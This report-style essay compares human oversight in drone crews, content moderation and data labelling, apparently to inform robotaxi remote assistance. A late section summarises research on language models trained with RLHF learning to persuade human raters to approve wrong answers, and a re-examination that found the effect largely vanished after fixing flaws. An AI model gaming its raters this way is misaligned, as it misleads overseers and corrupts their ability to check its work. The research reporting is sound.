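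Automated aircraft have had crashes that a pilot at the controls would probably have prevented. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) describes a Fire Scout helicopter that hovered at 500 feet while its damaged antennas caused it to register a height of 2 feet. On the command to land, it descended 2 feet, registered a landing and shut down its engine. A Global Hawk's planning software set a speed of 155 knots whenever two points on the route differed enough in altitude. Nobody had expected this rule to apply to two points on the ground. When the crew commanded the aircraft to taxi, it accelerated until it ran off the runway.

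In both cases the software worked as its designers intended. The Global Hawk's crew could have caught the error only if the screen had shown the planned taxi speed. Remote assistants have a similar problem when they approve a path without seeing how fast the car will drive or what it will do at the end of the path.

### Handovers

Drone crews often pass an aircraft from one control station to another in flight, and Williams found that nearly every type of drone had suffered mishaps as a result. Before one Hunter flight, a maintenance worker switched off the autopilot and forgot to switch it back on. The pilot who took off didn't need it, so didn't notice it was off. The pilot who took over expected it to be working and didn't see that the aircraft was descending until it was too late to recover.

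In another case, a Shadow was damaged on landing, and its crew sent a command to stop the engine. The aircraft's antenna was broken, so the command stayed in the ground station's software, waiting for an acknowledgement. The same station then took control of a second Shadow, which received the command and crashed. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, describes a 2006 crash in Arizona that began with failed displays, followed by a failed transfer of control between operators.

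In most of these cases the person taking over did not know how the system was set. Crews had checklists to prevent this, but they sometimes skipped steps. Williams suggested displaying all the critical settings during a transfer, and linking the two stations so that control passes only when the receiving station's settings match the sending station's.

A remote assistant who takes a request also takes over a situation that someone or something else has been handling. The assistant may not know that a colleague answered the same car a minute ago, or that the car has already tried to reverse. A short history at the top of the screen would help. The second Shadow's crash also suggests that remote assistance software should apply each answer only to the car and request that prompted it.

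### Practice and supervision

Errors made before take-off have become a large part of the US Army's problem with drone accidents. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, Koch (2021) describes a crew that failed to load terrain data and flew its aircraft into the ground. Another crew did not correctly set what its aircraft should do if it lost its connection, and the aircraft ran out of fuel.

Human error accounted for 40 per cent of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17 per cent in the previous three years. Over about the same time, the rate of less serious mishaps nearly doubled. These figures imply that human-error mishaps per flying hour rose roughly fourfold, while the rate of other mishaps rose by less than 50 per cent.

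Koch mainly blames poor supervision and skipped checklists. Another possible explanation is that crews were out of practice, since the Shadow fleet's flying time fell from 77,286 hours in 2017 to about 30,700 in 2021. But the larger Gray Eagle's flying hours fell by 30 per cent in 2021 without any change in its human-error share, which counts against that explanation. Hours per crew member would help to show whether lack of practice was a cause, but Koch gives only fleet totals.

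Too much supervision can also contribute to a crash. In September 2023 a Reaper flown from Ohio crashed into the sea in the Middle East. Investigators blamed an inexperienced pilot's errors, made worse by an overbearing supervisor, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*. Williams counted three earlier accidents in which other people overrode the pilot in command. Waymo needs a clear rule on who decides when an agent and a vendor's supervisor disagree.

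Military crews get far more preparation than most civilian drone pilots. A Reaper crew has an officer who flies and an enlisted sensor operator, and new crews go through a formal training unit. The FAA's basic certificate for flying small drones commercially requires a written test, then an online refresher every two years, but no flight test. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* (El Safany and Bromfield, 2025) analyzes 60 British accidents in which a drone went out of control. The pilots had a median of 38 hours of total experience and only 10.5 hours on the type they were flying.

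In more than half of the British cases, nobody tried to recover the aircraft. Some were probably beyond saving, since faults in design and manufacture were the most common cause of the accidents, but inexperience may also have played a part. More experienced pilots had fewer accidents, although there may also have been fewer of them flying. The two-person crew is the military practice most worth copying for remote assistance, at least for the few answers that could send a car past children.

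### Shifts, exhaustion and distress

Drone crews often work round-the-clock shifts from bases in their home country and return to their families after each shift. Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, surveyed 1,094 US Air Force crew members, about 49 per cent of those they contacted. On standard questionnaires, 10.7 per cent reported high distress, and 1.6 per cent had scores indicating a high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder.

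An earlier survey of 670 crew members, in 2010, found high distress in about 20 per cent and a high risk of PTSD in 5 per cent. The comparable PTSD figure was 2 per cent for airmen in non-combat jobs at the same base and 12 to 17 per cent for soldiers back from Iraq or Afghanistan. The apparent improvement is puzzling, because the share of respondents on evening or night shifts rose from 43 to 82 per cent between the surveys. Researchers had also switched from paper forms handed out in person to a website. More than half of the crews did not respond in 2010, and about half did not respond to the later survey. Those who did not respond may have been doing better or worse than the rest.

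In both surveys, crews complained mainly about understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours, rather than combat. In 2010 they also mentioned the strain of staying vigilant. Remote assistants could face any of these problems.

Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas (2011), in *Facets of Occupational Burnout Among U.S. Air Force*, compared 296 full-time crew members with 130 from the National Guard and Reserve. High emotional exhaustion affected 26 per cent of the full-timers and 14 per cent of the others. Shift work alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because just over half of each group attributed a moderate or large amount of their stress to it. Full-timers were also more likely to report longer hours and worries about postings and promotion.

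Ouma and colleagues recommended shorter hours, fewer shift changes, better workstations and regular psychological checks. They did not test whether these measures work, but a robotaxi company could start with fewer shift changes, which would cost little. The later Air Force questionnaire took about 20 minutes, so a company could easily run something similar.

Remote assistants' routine work does not expose them to the distress that comes from killing people on a screen or watching them die. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* describes drone operators who dwell on past decisions and have dreams shaped by guilt. A remote assistant whose answer contributed to a child's death might react similarly, but this would be rare. Congress has ordered a new study of drone crews' mental health, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

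### One person and many aircraft

Delivery drones fly programmed routes, and companies such as Wing and Zipline have one person supervise several at once. Developers have also planned a system that would let one pilot control up to six Reapers. These arrangements are weak support for high ratios of cars to remote assistants, because the work differs in two ways.

The air is much emptier than a street. A delivery drone rarely has to interpret a police officer's gesture or decide whether a van is parked or waiting, so its supervisor should get fewer requests for help. But a car that needs help can usually stop and wait, while a drone has to hover, turn back or land before its battery runs out. If a sudden storm affects all 20 drones under one supervisor and each needs 30 seconds of attention, the last will wait nine and a half minutes. The number of drones one person can safely supervise therefore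 depends heavily on what each can do without help, and the same number isn't necessarily safe for cars.

### Reporting mistakes without blame

Aviation also collects confidential reports of errors that did not end in a crash. Pilots send them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs so that reports do not go straight to the regulator, the FAA. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. By 2025 the system had handled nearly 700 reports about drones, around 18 a month, according to DRONELIFE.

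Voluntary reports cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority believes that drone users report fewer incidents than the rest of aviation does, according to its *RPAS Safety Reporting Project*. But the reports can reveal a confusing screen or a badly worded question before anyone is hurt.

Waymo's practice of withdrawing an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake protects the next car. It also gives agents who notice their own wrong answers a reason not to report them, especially if no harm resulted and a reviewer is unlikely to pick that case. The company could keep the retraining but promise that agents who report their own errors will not lose pay or their jobs. An outside body could collect reports from all the companies, as NASA does for pilots, so that an agent at one company could warn the others about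 a problem they share.

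## Studies of content moderators

Content moderators, who decide whether social media posts break a platform's rules, work more like remote assistants than like most drone crews, who control one aircraft for hours at a time. Moderators sit far from the people their decisions affect and take one short case after another from a queue of posts flagged by users or software. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) cites earlier research in which moderators often had about 10 to 30 seconds per decision and sometimes made thousands in a shift. Many work for vendors abroad, and their managers score them on accuracy and speed, much as Waymo scores its agents.

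| | Content moderators | Remote assistants |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a case | A user's report or a software flag | Usually a vehicle's request |
| Time per case | Often 10 to 30 seconds | Some seconds on average at Waymo |
| Employer | Often a vendor | A vendor for Waymo's Philippine staff; mostly the company itself elsewhere |
| Material | Ordinary posts mixed with violence, hatred and sexual abuse | Street scenes, rarely a crash |
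| Cost of waiting | A harmful post stays up longer | A vehicle may block the road |
| Undoing a mistake | The platform can restore or remove the post | Nobody can undo a manoeuvre |

The last difference is smaller than it looks, because a decision to leave a post up can do permanent harm. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) recounts the murder of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor. A group of men shot him outside his home in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. His son is suing Meta, Facebook's owner, and alleges that its algorithms amplified such posts.

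### Sixty seconds a case

A separate lawsuit produced a detailed account of moderators' targets in Nairobi, where the outsourcing firm Sama reviewed Facebook posts for Meta until 2023. In *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court (2023) summarised a sworn statement by Mahlet Yilma, whom Sama recruited as an Amharic speaker. She stated that she was instructed to watch the first and last 15 seconds of each video and to keep her average handling time at 60 seconds or less, and that she had to decide on 500 to 1,000 items a day.

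Annpeace Alwala, a vice-president at Sama, denied that anyone had to finish an item within 60 seconds. She called Yilma's numbers impossible, because 1,000 items at a minute each would take more than 16 hours. But Yilma described 60 seconds as a maximum, and many items may take much less. Another moderator described eight-hour days, and Alwala listed an hour for lunch and two 15-minute breaks. If lunch and the breaks fell within the eight hours, a moderator would average 23 seconds per item to review 1,000 items, or 47 seconds to review 500. Both speeds are plausible, and 23 seconds is within the range that Spence and DeMarco cite.

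Alwala also stated that Sama did not discipline or dismiss moderators over speed. The court has not yet tested either account at a full hearing. If Yilma's account is right, some errors resulted from following the instructions, since a moderator who did so would miss a killing in the middle of a long video.

### How an accuracy score is made

A moderator's quality score usually comes from an auditor, often from the same vendor, who reviews a sample of the moderator's past decisions and marks each one right or wrong. The score is the share marked right, so it measures agreement with the auditor.

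Suppose that every decision is either "remove" or "keep", that the moderator is right with probability *p* and the auditor with probability *q*, and that they make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If the moderator is right 90 per cent of the time and the auditor 95 per cent, they agree 86 per cent of the time, so the score understates the moderator's accuracy.

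When the moderator and the auditor make the same mistakes, the score overstates the moderator's accuracy. This is probably the more common problem, because they have the same training and the same rulebook. If both watch only the first and last 15 seconds of a video, they will miss a killing in the middle and the vendor will record a correct decision. A moderator who recognises an insult in a dialect that the auditor doesn't know will lose a mark for a correct decision, and may then learn to predict the auditor instead of judging the post.

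Chance also affects moderators' weekly scores. Suppose a vendor samples 50 decisions a week and sets a target of 98 per cent, both invented numbers. A moderator who agrees with the auditor on 98 per cent of all decisions will still miss the target in about one week in four, because the sample will happen to include two or more disagreements. A manager who withdraws a certificate or a bonus after one bad week will therefore often penalise a moderator for chance variation in the sample.

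Robotaxi companies can check a remote agent's answers more easily than social media companies can check a moderator's decisions. Stored video can often show whether a bus's lights were flashing, but whether a post counts as hate speech depends on how someone interprets a policy. For judgement calls, Waymo could have two reviewers answer separately, without seeing the agent's answer, and publish how often they disagree.

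### What platforms report in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes platforms publish far more about their moderation than any robotaxi company has published about its remote staff. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), platforms must give indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their *automated* moderation, and the European Commission's templates specify accuracy, precision and recall. Platforms must also explain how they calculated these figures, and the largest ones must break them down by official EU language.

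The Act contains no equivalent requirement for decisions by people. It does require the largest platforms to count their moderators for each official language, and platforms to count the decisions they reverse after complaints. The first count can show that a platform has no moderators for Maltese, but it doesn't measure how well moderators judge posts. The reversal rate covers only the decisions that users contested. These may be the most doubtful ones, which would make moderators look worse than they are, but many people with a good case never complain.

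*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use the new templates. The table gives the platforms' own figures for their moderation software. Precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the software flagged.

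| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube's accuracy figure for users' posts, 98.9 per cent, shows little about how well its software finds posts that break the rules. If all three of YouTube's figures come from the same set of items, they imply that about 1.1 per cent of those items broke the rules and that the software caught about one in 670 of the items that did. Software that left everything up would have been almost exactly as accurate. The low recall may have an innocent explanation, for example that YouTube passes most suspicious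 posts to people.

High precision can still leave many mistakes. Facebook reported that in six months it took 171.8 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service. If 4 per cent of them were wrong, as its precision figure suggests, it would have made nearly 7 million errors.

Even with these reports, outsiders cannot reliably separate the software's decisions from people's. Platforms also have to send the EU a record of each decision, and these records often conflict with the reports. X labelled nearly all its decisions as non-automated although it acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but labelled no individual decision as fully automated. To find out how well people do this work, a regulator must first make companies record consistently which decisions people made.

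Averages across languages are another weakness. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages, while X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country instead. In a web page filed in the Nairobi case, Meta wrote that its partner companies employed more than 15,000 reviewers and that its teams covered over 50 languages. That averages about 300 reviewers per language, but the distribution is surely uneven. A platform could have an excellent overall score while only a handful of overworked people reviewed content in a less widely spoken language. A robotaxi company's average could similarly hide weak oversight in a new city.

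### Surveys of moderators' health

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. The participants answered the CORE-10, a ten-question measure of psychological distress scored from 0 to 40. About 24 per cent scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 34 per cent scored 13 or more, a level that psychologists associate with clinical depression. On a separate scale, 29 per cent had low wellbeing.

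The earlier study that the newer survey was designed to replicate had found higher distress, with 48 per cent of moderators scoring 13 or more. Its researchers recruited people through an anonymous online survey, so nobody knows how many moderators saw the invitation, and those traumatised by the job may have been more willing to answer. This is a much smaller problem in the newer survey, which had an 80 per cent response rate. The share for the whole company would lie between 27 per cent, if none of the missing moderators had scored 13 or more, and 47 per cent, if all of them had.

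The survey left out people who had already quit, probably including those the work harmed most. Participants had been in the job for less than two years on average. A questionnaire score is not a diagnosis. The survey also had no comparison group of similar workers in the same countries, so it cannot show how much of the distress comes from the job.

Comparing moderators with each other is more informative. The 29 per cent who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and they had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Moderators who saw such material weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. This suggests that the material itself does harm, at least when moderators see it every day. But moderators judged for themselves what was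 distressing, and those who were already struggling may have found more of the material distressing.

Half of the 89 participants who had moved from customer support said that moderating had improved their wellbeing.

There is weak evidence that support programmes help. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (*p* = 0.036), but did not have significantly lower distress or better wellbeing. With three outcomes tested, one result at that level could easily be due to chance. Moderators were more positive when asked directly, with 61 per cent thinking that the service made them feel heard or valued and 40 per cent that it had improved their mental health. Those who worried about its confidentiality were considerably more distressed. The worry could cause some of the distress, or distressed people could worry more because they have more to hide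 from an employer.

### The medical evidence from Nairobi

*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient at a Barcelona hospital who was diagnosed with PTSD linked to working as a content moderator. Because this is a single case, it can't be used to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators.

In the Nairobi case, Sama's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators had produced only one medical report. In it, the psychiatrist Pius Kigamwa connected Yilma's insomnia with her changing hours of sleep and recommended day shifts while she recovered. Yilma stated that Sama moved her to days for only a week, and Alwala replied that she had requested only a week. The report is therefore stronger evidence that erratic night shifts harmed her than that violent videos did, although other moderators swore that they had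 nightmares and flashbacks after watching killings.

Much more medical evidence followed in December 2024. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 of the roughly 185 moderators in the case and classed 81 per cent as having severe PTSD. Even if none of the others had it, that would be nearly two-thirds of the claimants. A clinical assessment is stronger evidence than a short questionnaire. But those assessed had volunteered and were seeking compensation, and moderators who felt well had less reason to join the lawsuit, so the result cannot be used to estimate the rate among moderators in general. The judge has yet to decide what caused the illness.

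Alwala replied that moderators could blur images, turn them black and white and mute videos. Alwala added that they had a counselling session every two weeks and could ask for more at any time, and that Sama assessed recruits' resilience before they began. Fasica Gebrekidan, who reviewed footage of the war in Tigray, said the counsellors mostly nodded and listened. A company can provide all of this support and still assign someone to watch killings all day, so the two accounts could both be true.

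### Who can correct a mistake

The moderators applied rules written by Meta and worked in software built for reviewing posts on Meta's platforms. Sama hired them and enforced the quality standards. According to Alwala, Meta had no direct contract with the Kenyan company, because it had hired Sama's parent, which subcontracted the work.

This arrangement makes errors in the rules hard to correct. A moderator who notices that a rule produces bad decisions in Tigrinya has to convince a team leader, whose firm has to convince its client. Meanwhile, the moderator loses marks for departing from the rule. Raising the problem outside the company is riskier. Gebrekidan stated that a confidentiality agreement barred her from discussing the work with anyone, including her family. Some secrecy is necessary to protect users' privacy, but a total ban also keeps researchers and regulators from hearing about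 bad rules.

A vendor may hesitate to bring bad news to a client that can end the contract. Telus International, another contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a minority union is asking a court to cancel the redundancies, which the union calls retaliation against workers for exercising their rights. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama announced the redundancies after losing a Meta contract. These cases show how much a vendor stands to lose, though they don't prove that either vendor concealed anything.

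### Who the employer is

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. A larger group of moderators also sued in March 2023, after Sama gave up moderation and announced it would dismiss its moderators. They allege that the redundancies were a sham and that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta replies that it never employed them and had no influence over the redundancies.

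In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya found that Meta was the moderators' principal employer. He reasoned that Meta provided the work, the digital workplace, the performance requirements and the money, while Sama recruited, trained and managed the moderators and provided the building. He ordered the companies to keep the moderators on and to provide proper psychiatric care until the trial. Mediation failed, and in December 2023 the court refused to hold Meta in contempt, according to Nothias, in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*.

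The Court of Appeal issued two decisions on 20 September 2024. In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), it held that Ongaya had made a "grave error" by reaching final conclusions before anyone had cross-examined the witnesses. It lifted his orders, as Muthoni (2024) reported in *Loss and win for Meta and moderators*. According to AP, Meta lost its other appeal, in which it argued that Kenyan courts could not hear the case. The moderators can therefore pursue Meta in Kenya, but they have to prove again that it was their employer.

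On 22 April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta executive and several people who had given statements for Sama to appear for cross-examination, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators dispute the executive's statements that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissals and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The court had combined the two petitions, which now involve 187 former moderators, but had not set a date for the main hearing. In November, a Kenyan rights group called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing, and Meta's responsibility was still undecided, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

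More than four years after Motaung sued, no court has decided who is responsible for the moderators' health. A pedestrian injured because of a remote assistant's mistake, or an assistant who became ill, might likewise spend years establishing which company to sue. Waymo could shorten such disputes by publishing the parts of its vendor contracts that allocate responsibility for training, supervision and harm. Ongaya based his conclusion partly on the absence of such a contract from the court record.

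### What carries over to remote assistants

Remote assistants probably do not experience trauma at the high rates found among moderators. They mostly look at roadworks and double-parked vans, and few would see a serious injury even once a month. Spence and DeMarco's figures imply that moderators without daily exposure averaged a little over 9 on the CORE-10, which is within its non-clinical range. Waymo's Event Response Team is an exception because it handles collisions, and a company could reasonably offer members of such a team the kind of counselling that moderators get.

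The problem of night work carries over more easily to remote assistants, because the harm does not depend on what they see on the screen. Kigamwa's report is only one case, but drone crews also complained about rotating shifts, and some of Waymo's agents work overnight. Worries about confidentiality probably carry over too, since they could discourage assistants from seeing a counsellor.

Scoring is the closest match between content moderation and remote assistance, since vendors can audit a yes-or-no answer about a street much as they audit a decision about a post. Accuracy scores are also more misleading in remote assistance, where serious hazards are probably rarer than rule-breaking posts. If one in 100 paths that assistants are asked to confirm as clear is blocked, an assistant who always answers "clear" would be 99 per cent accurate but would identify none of the blocked paths, a recall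 of zero. Companies should therefore report recall for each dangerous type of request, such as the share of school buses with active signals that assistants correctly identified.

It is much less certain that the pressure for speed carries over. Moderators' accounts show that a 60-second target can feel oppressive, but not that it causes more errors, and Sama denies that the pressure existed. Platforms and robotaxi companies both record handling times and audit decisions, so either could use those records to test whether time pressure causes more errors. They would have to compare cases of similar difficulty, because people take longer over hard cases and also get more of them wrong.

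## Studies of data labellers and raters of AI output

Like content moderators, data labellers make short decisions about one item at a time, but developers use labellers' decisions to train software, so a mistake can affect how a system behaves long afterwards. Some labellers draw boxes around cars and pedestrians in driving footage so that a driverless car's software can learn to recognise them. Others tag text by topic or tone. Raters of AI output compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one, or review conversations that software has flagged as possible misuse.

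Labelling and rating are a form of oversight because they set what a system learns to treat as correct. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that this model scores highly. If raters approve convincing falsehoods, the chatbot learns to produce more of them. Some ratings are used only to measure a system's performance. Google stated that its raters' scores "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it judge how well its products work overall, according to Android Authority. Such scores could still influence which version the company releases.

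Software can reproduce most of the wrong labels in a dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports an audit of a popular collection of 400,000 scanned documents, which found that about 10.5 per cent had the wrong label. The best published model matches 98.8 per cent of the labels in the test set. If that set has the same share of wrong labels, the model must repeat nearly nine in ten of them. It may have memorised some, since about 35 per cent of the test documents have a near-duplicate in the training data.

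### How employers check labels

Employers usually start with written guidelines that define each category, then admit only workers who pass a test or have a good record. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), researchers hired 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label posts about US elections. Each worker needed more than 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate above 95 per cent and the site's "Master" status. Three workers labelled each post, and they earned about $15 an hour.

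Employers also plant questions whose answers they already know, which reveals both how often a worker is wrong and in which direction. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), one person checked whether images had the right labels. On the planted items, this checker missed 29 per cent of the wrong labels and raised no false alarms. The researchers used those rates to correct the checker's other results:

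true share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

In a hypothetical case where the checker flagged 10 per cent of the labels, about 14 per cent would actually be wrong. A robotaxi company could test the people who audit its remote assistants in the same way, because an auditor who misses many wrong answers makes the assistants look better than they are.

When several people label the same item, employers measure how far they agree. Raw agreement can mislead if one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people each call 90 per cent of roads clear. They would agree 82 per cent of the time even if they answered at random. A statistic called kappa allows for this:

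kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two agree on 90 per cent of roads, kappa is only 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa is also very uncertain when one answer is rare. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared people's ratings of chatbot answers with an AI judge's. Only 9 of the 73 cases were positive, and the confidence interval for kappa ran from 0.42 to 1.00. Dangerous requests to remote assistants are probably rarer still, so a company would need a large sample of them to measure agreement.

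### What a majority vote can fix

The simplest way to combine several people's answers is to take the majority. If three raters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability *p*, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, the probability that all three are right is 0.729 and the probability that exactly two are right is 0.243. Their majority vote is therefore right 97.2 per cent of the time, which cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent.

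The gain disappears if the raters make the same mistakes. Suppose one item in ten is so confusing that everyone gets it wrong, and everyone gets the rest right. Each rater is still right 90 per cent of the time, and the majority does no better. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which one item in 20 misleads everyone and the raters' other mistakes are independent.

| Number of raters | All mistakes independent | Half of each rater's mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
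|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% | 90% |
| 11 | 99.97% | 95.0% | 90% |

When raters share half of their mistakes, adding more raters cannot raise the accuracy of the majority vote above 95 per cent. Clearer guidelines could, because they address the confusion that the raters share.

Raters are often subject to the same influences. The five raters in *The Granularity Gap* treated refusing a request and not flattering the user as almost the same quality, while AI judges from three laboratories distinguished them. The researchers could not settle whether untrained people ought to distinguish the two, but a vote among the five would have hidden the disagreement with the AI judges. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), ten people judged each of 30 chatbot answers after reading an AI judge's verdict and reasons. The majority agreed with the AI judge every time. The researchers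 warned that the reasons had probably swayed the participants, in which case their judgments amounted to far fewer than ten independent checks.

### Errors in standard test sets

The best-known count of label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). The team used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets. For most of the sets, five Mechanical Turk workers then checked each flagged item. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong. The team estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of all labels were wrong on average, and about 6 per cent in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These are minimums because the software would not have flagged every error. Most of the errors were systematic rather than random, and even a unanimous correction by five workers was sometimes wrong.

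In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four image collections, two of which, KITTI and Cityscapes, contain street scenes. Workers marked every possible object with a dot, and later workers added any that the earlier ones had missed. Others then drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained.

The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose from 39,597 to 63,348, an increase of 60 per cent. That increase overstates the original labellers' errors, because it includes objects in areas that KITTI's creators had deliberately marked "don't care". When Penquitt and colleagues counted only larger objects that the judges identified with high confidence, the objects missing from the original labels equalled 2.4 per cent of the original total in KITTI and 3.6 per cent in Cityscapes.

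Penquitt and colleagues concluded that missing objects were the main source of error in all four collections. But on their stricter count, badly placed boxes were more common than missing objects in three of the four, including KITTI. Wrong names were the rarest error on both counts. People who find an object can usually say what it is, but they easily overlook objects that nobody has pointed out. Remote assistants may also overlook anything left out of the car's question.

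The judges saw the name that an earlier worker had proposed for each object. In one collection, this raised support for the proposed name by 17 percentage points for kitchen objects. In KITTI it made almost no difference, perhaps because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart. The effect resembles automation bias and may therefore be stronger when the picture is ambiguous, which is also when driverless cars tend to request help.

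### Workers who hand the task to a chatbot

A labeller who pastes the task into a chatbot does not provide the human judgement the employer is paying for. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had used a chatbot to summarise research abstracts.

The rate now seems to depend heavily on where an employer recruits. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded how 250 people filled in an online survey in the summer of 2025. They suspected chatbot use by 8 per cent of participants from Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 84 per cent of those from Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98 per cent, so a good record was little protection. The researchers could not identify chatbot text with certainty, and copying and pasting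 is easier in a survey with written answers than in a task such as drawing boxes on images.

When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell to at least 27.5 per cent, but 29 per cent of the responses were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. Many of these workers evidently preferred any quick answer to a careful one, and the block did not change that.

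In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot text, and nearly two-thirds of those 44 treated unusually fast completion as a warning sign. Xu and Malkin's results cast doubt on that sign, because their suspected chatbot users took longer, with a median of about 10 minutes compared with 6 for everyone else, though the difference was not statistically significant.

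Chatbots also weaken majority voting. If three workers paste the same item into the same chatbot, the three answers the employer pays for amount to roughly one opinion.

### Persuasive answers and three-minute limits

Raters can also work honestly and still approve falsehoods. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right. They read a language model's argument for one of the answers. In a second task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

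The researchers compared models' answers from before and after RLHF. The training barely made the models more accurate, but it made the raters worse at judging the answers. In one version of the story task, raters approved 47 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 70 per cent after it. The students' overall error rate on programs rose from 31 to 46 per cent. A majority vote would not have helped with the story task, because if three independent raters each had a 70 per cent chance of approving a wrong answer, the majority would approve it 78 per cent of the time.

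*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later re-examination of the code published in ICLR Blogposts, found serious flaws in the training. The software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. With the full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training and the tendency to mislead disappeared. The re-examination tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with people.

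The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading chatbots. It is much better evidence about the raters, who approved most of the persuasive wrong answers they were shown.

The time limit made the story task nearly impossible. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 3,800 words. To read one in three minutes, a rater would have had to read at about five times the normal speed. Even before the training, the raters were wrong 41 to 43 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It would be unfair to call them incompetent, and more practice would not have enabled them to read the stories in time.

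### Pay, contracts and the cost of speaking up

Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford project that scores employers on working conditions, produced the most detailed recent study of a labelling vendor. It assessed Sama, the firm that once moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi. Sama has more than 3,000 workers in Kenya and roughly 300 in Uganda, who label data for clients that include developers of autonomous vehicles. In August 2025 Sama raised its minimum pay in Kenya to 30,805 shillings (about $238) a month, or roughly $1.20 an hour for a 45-hour week.

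Fairwork's score for Sama fell from 5 out of 10 in 2023 to 3 in 2025. The drop doesn't mean that conditions got worse, because Fairwork gave points for promises in 2023 but counted only what Sama had done in 2025. Some conditions had improved. For example, contracts now lasted as long as the client's project. But Sama still offered no permanent contracts, and workers whose contracts ended could wait on "the bench" without pay, hoping for another.

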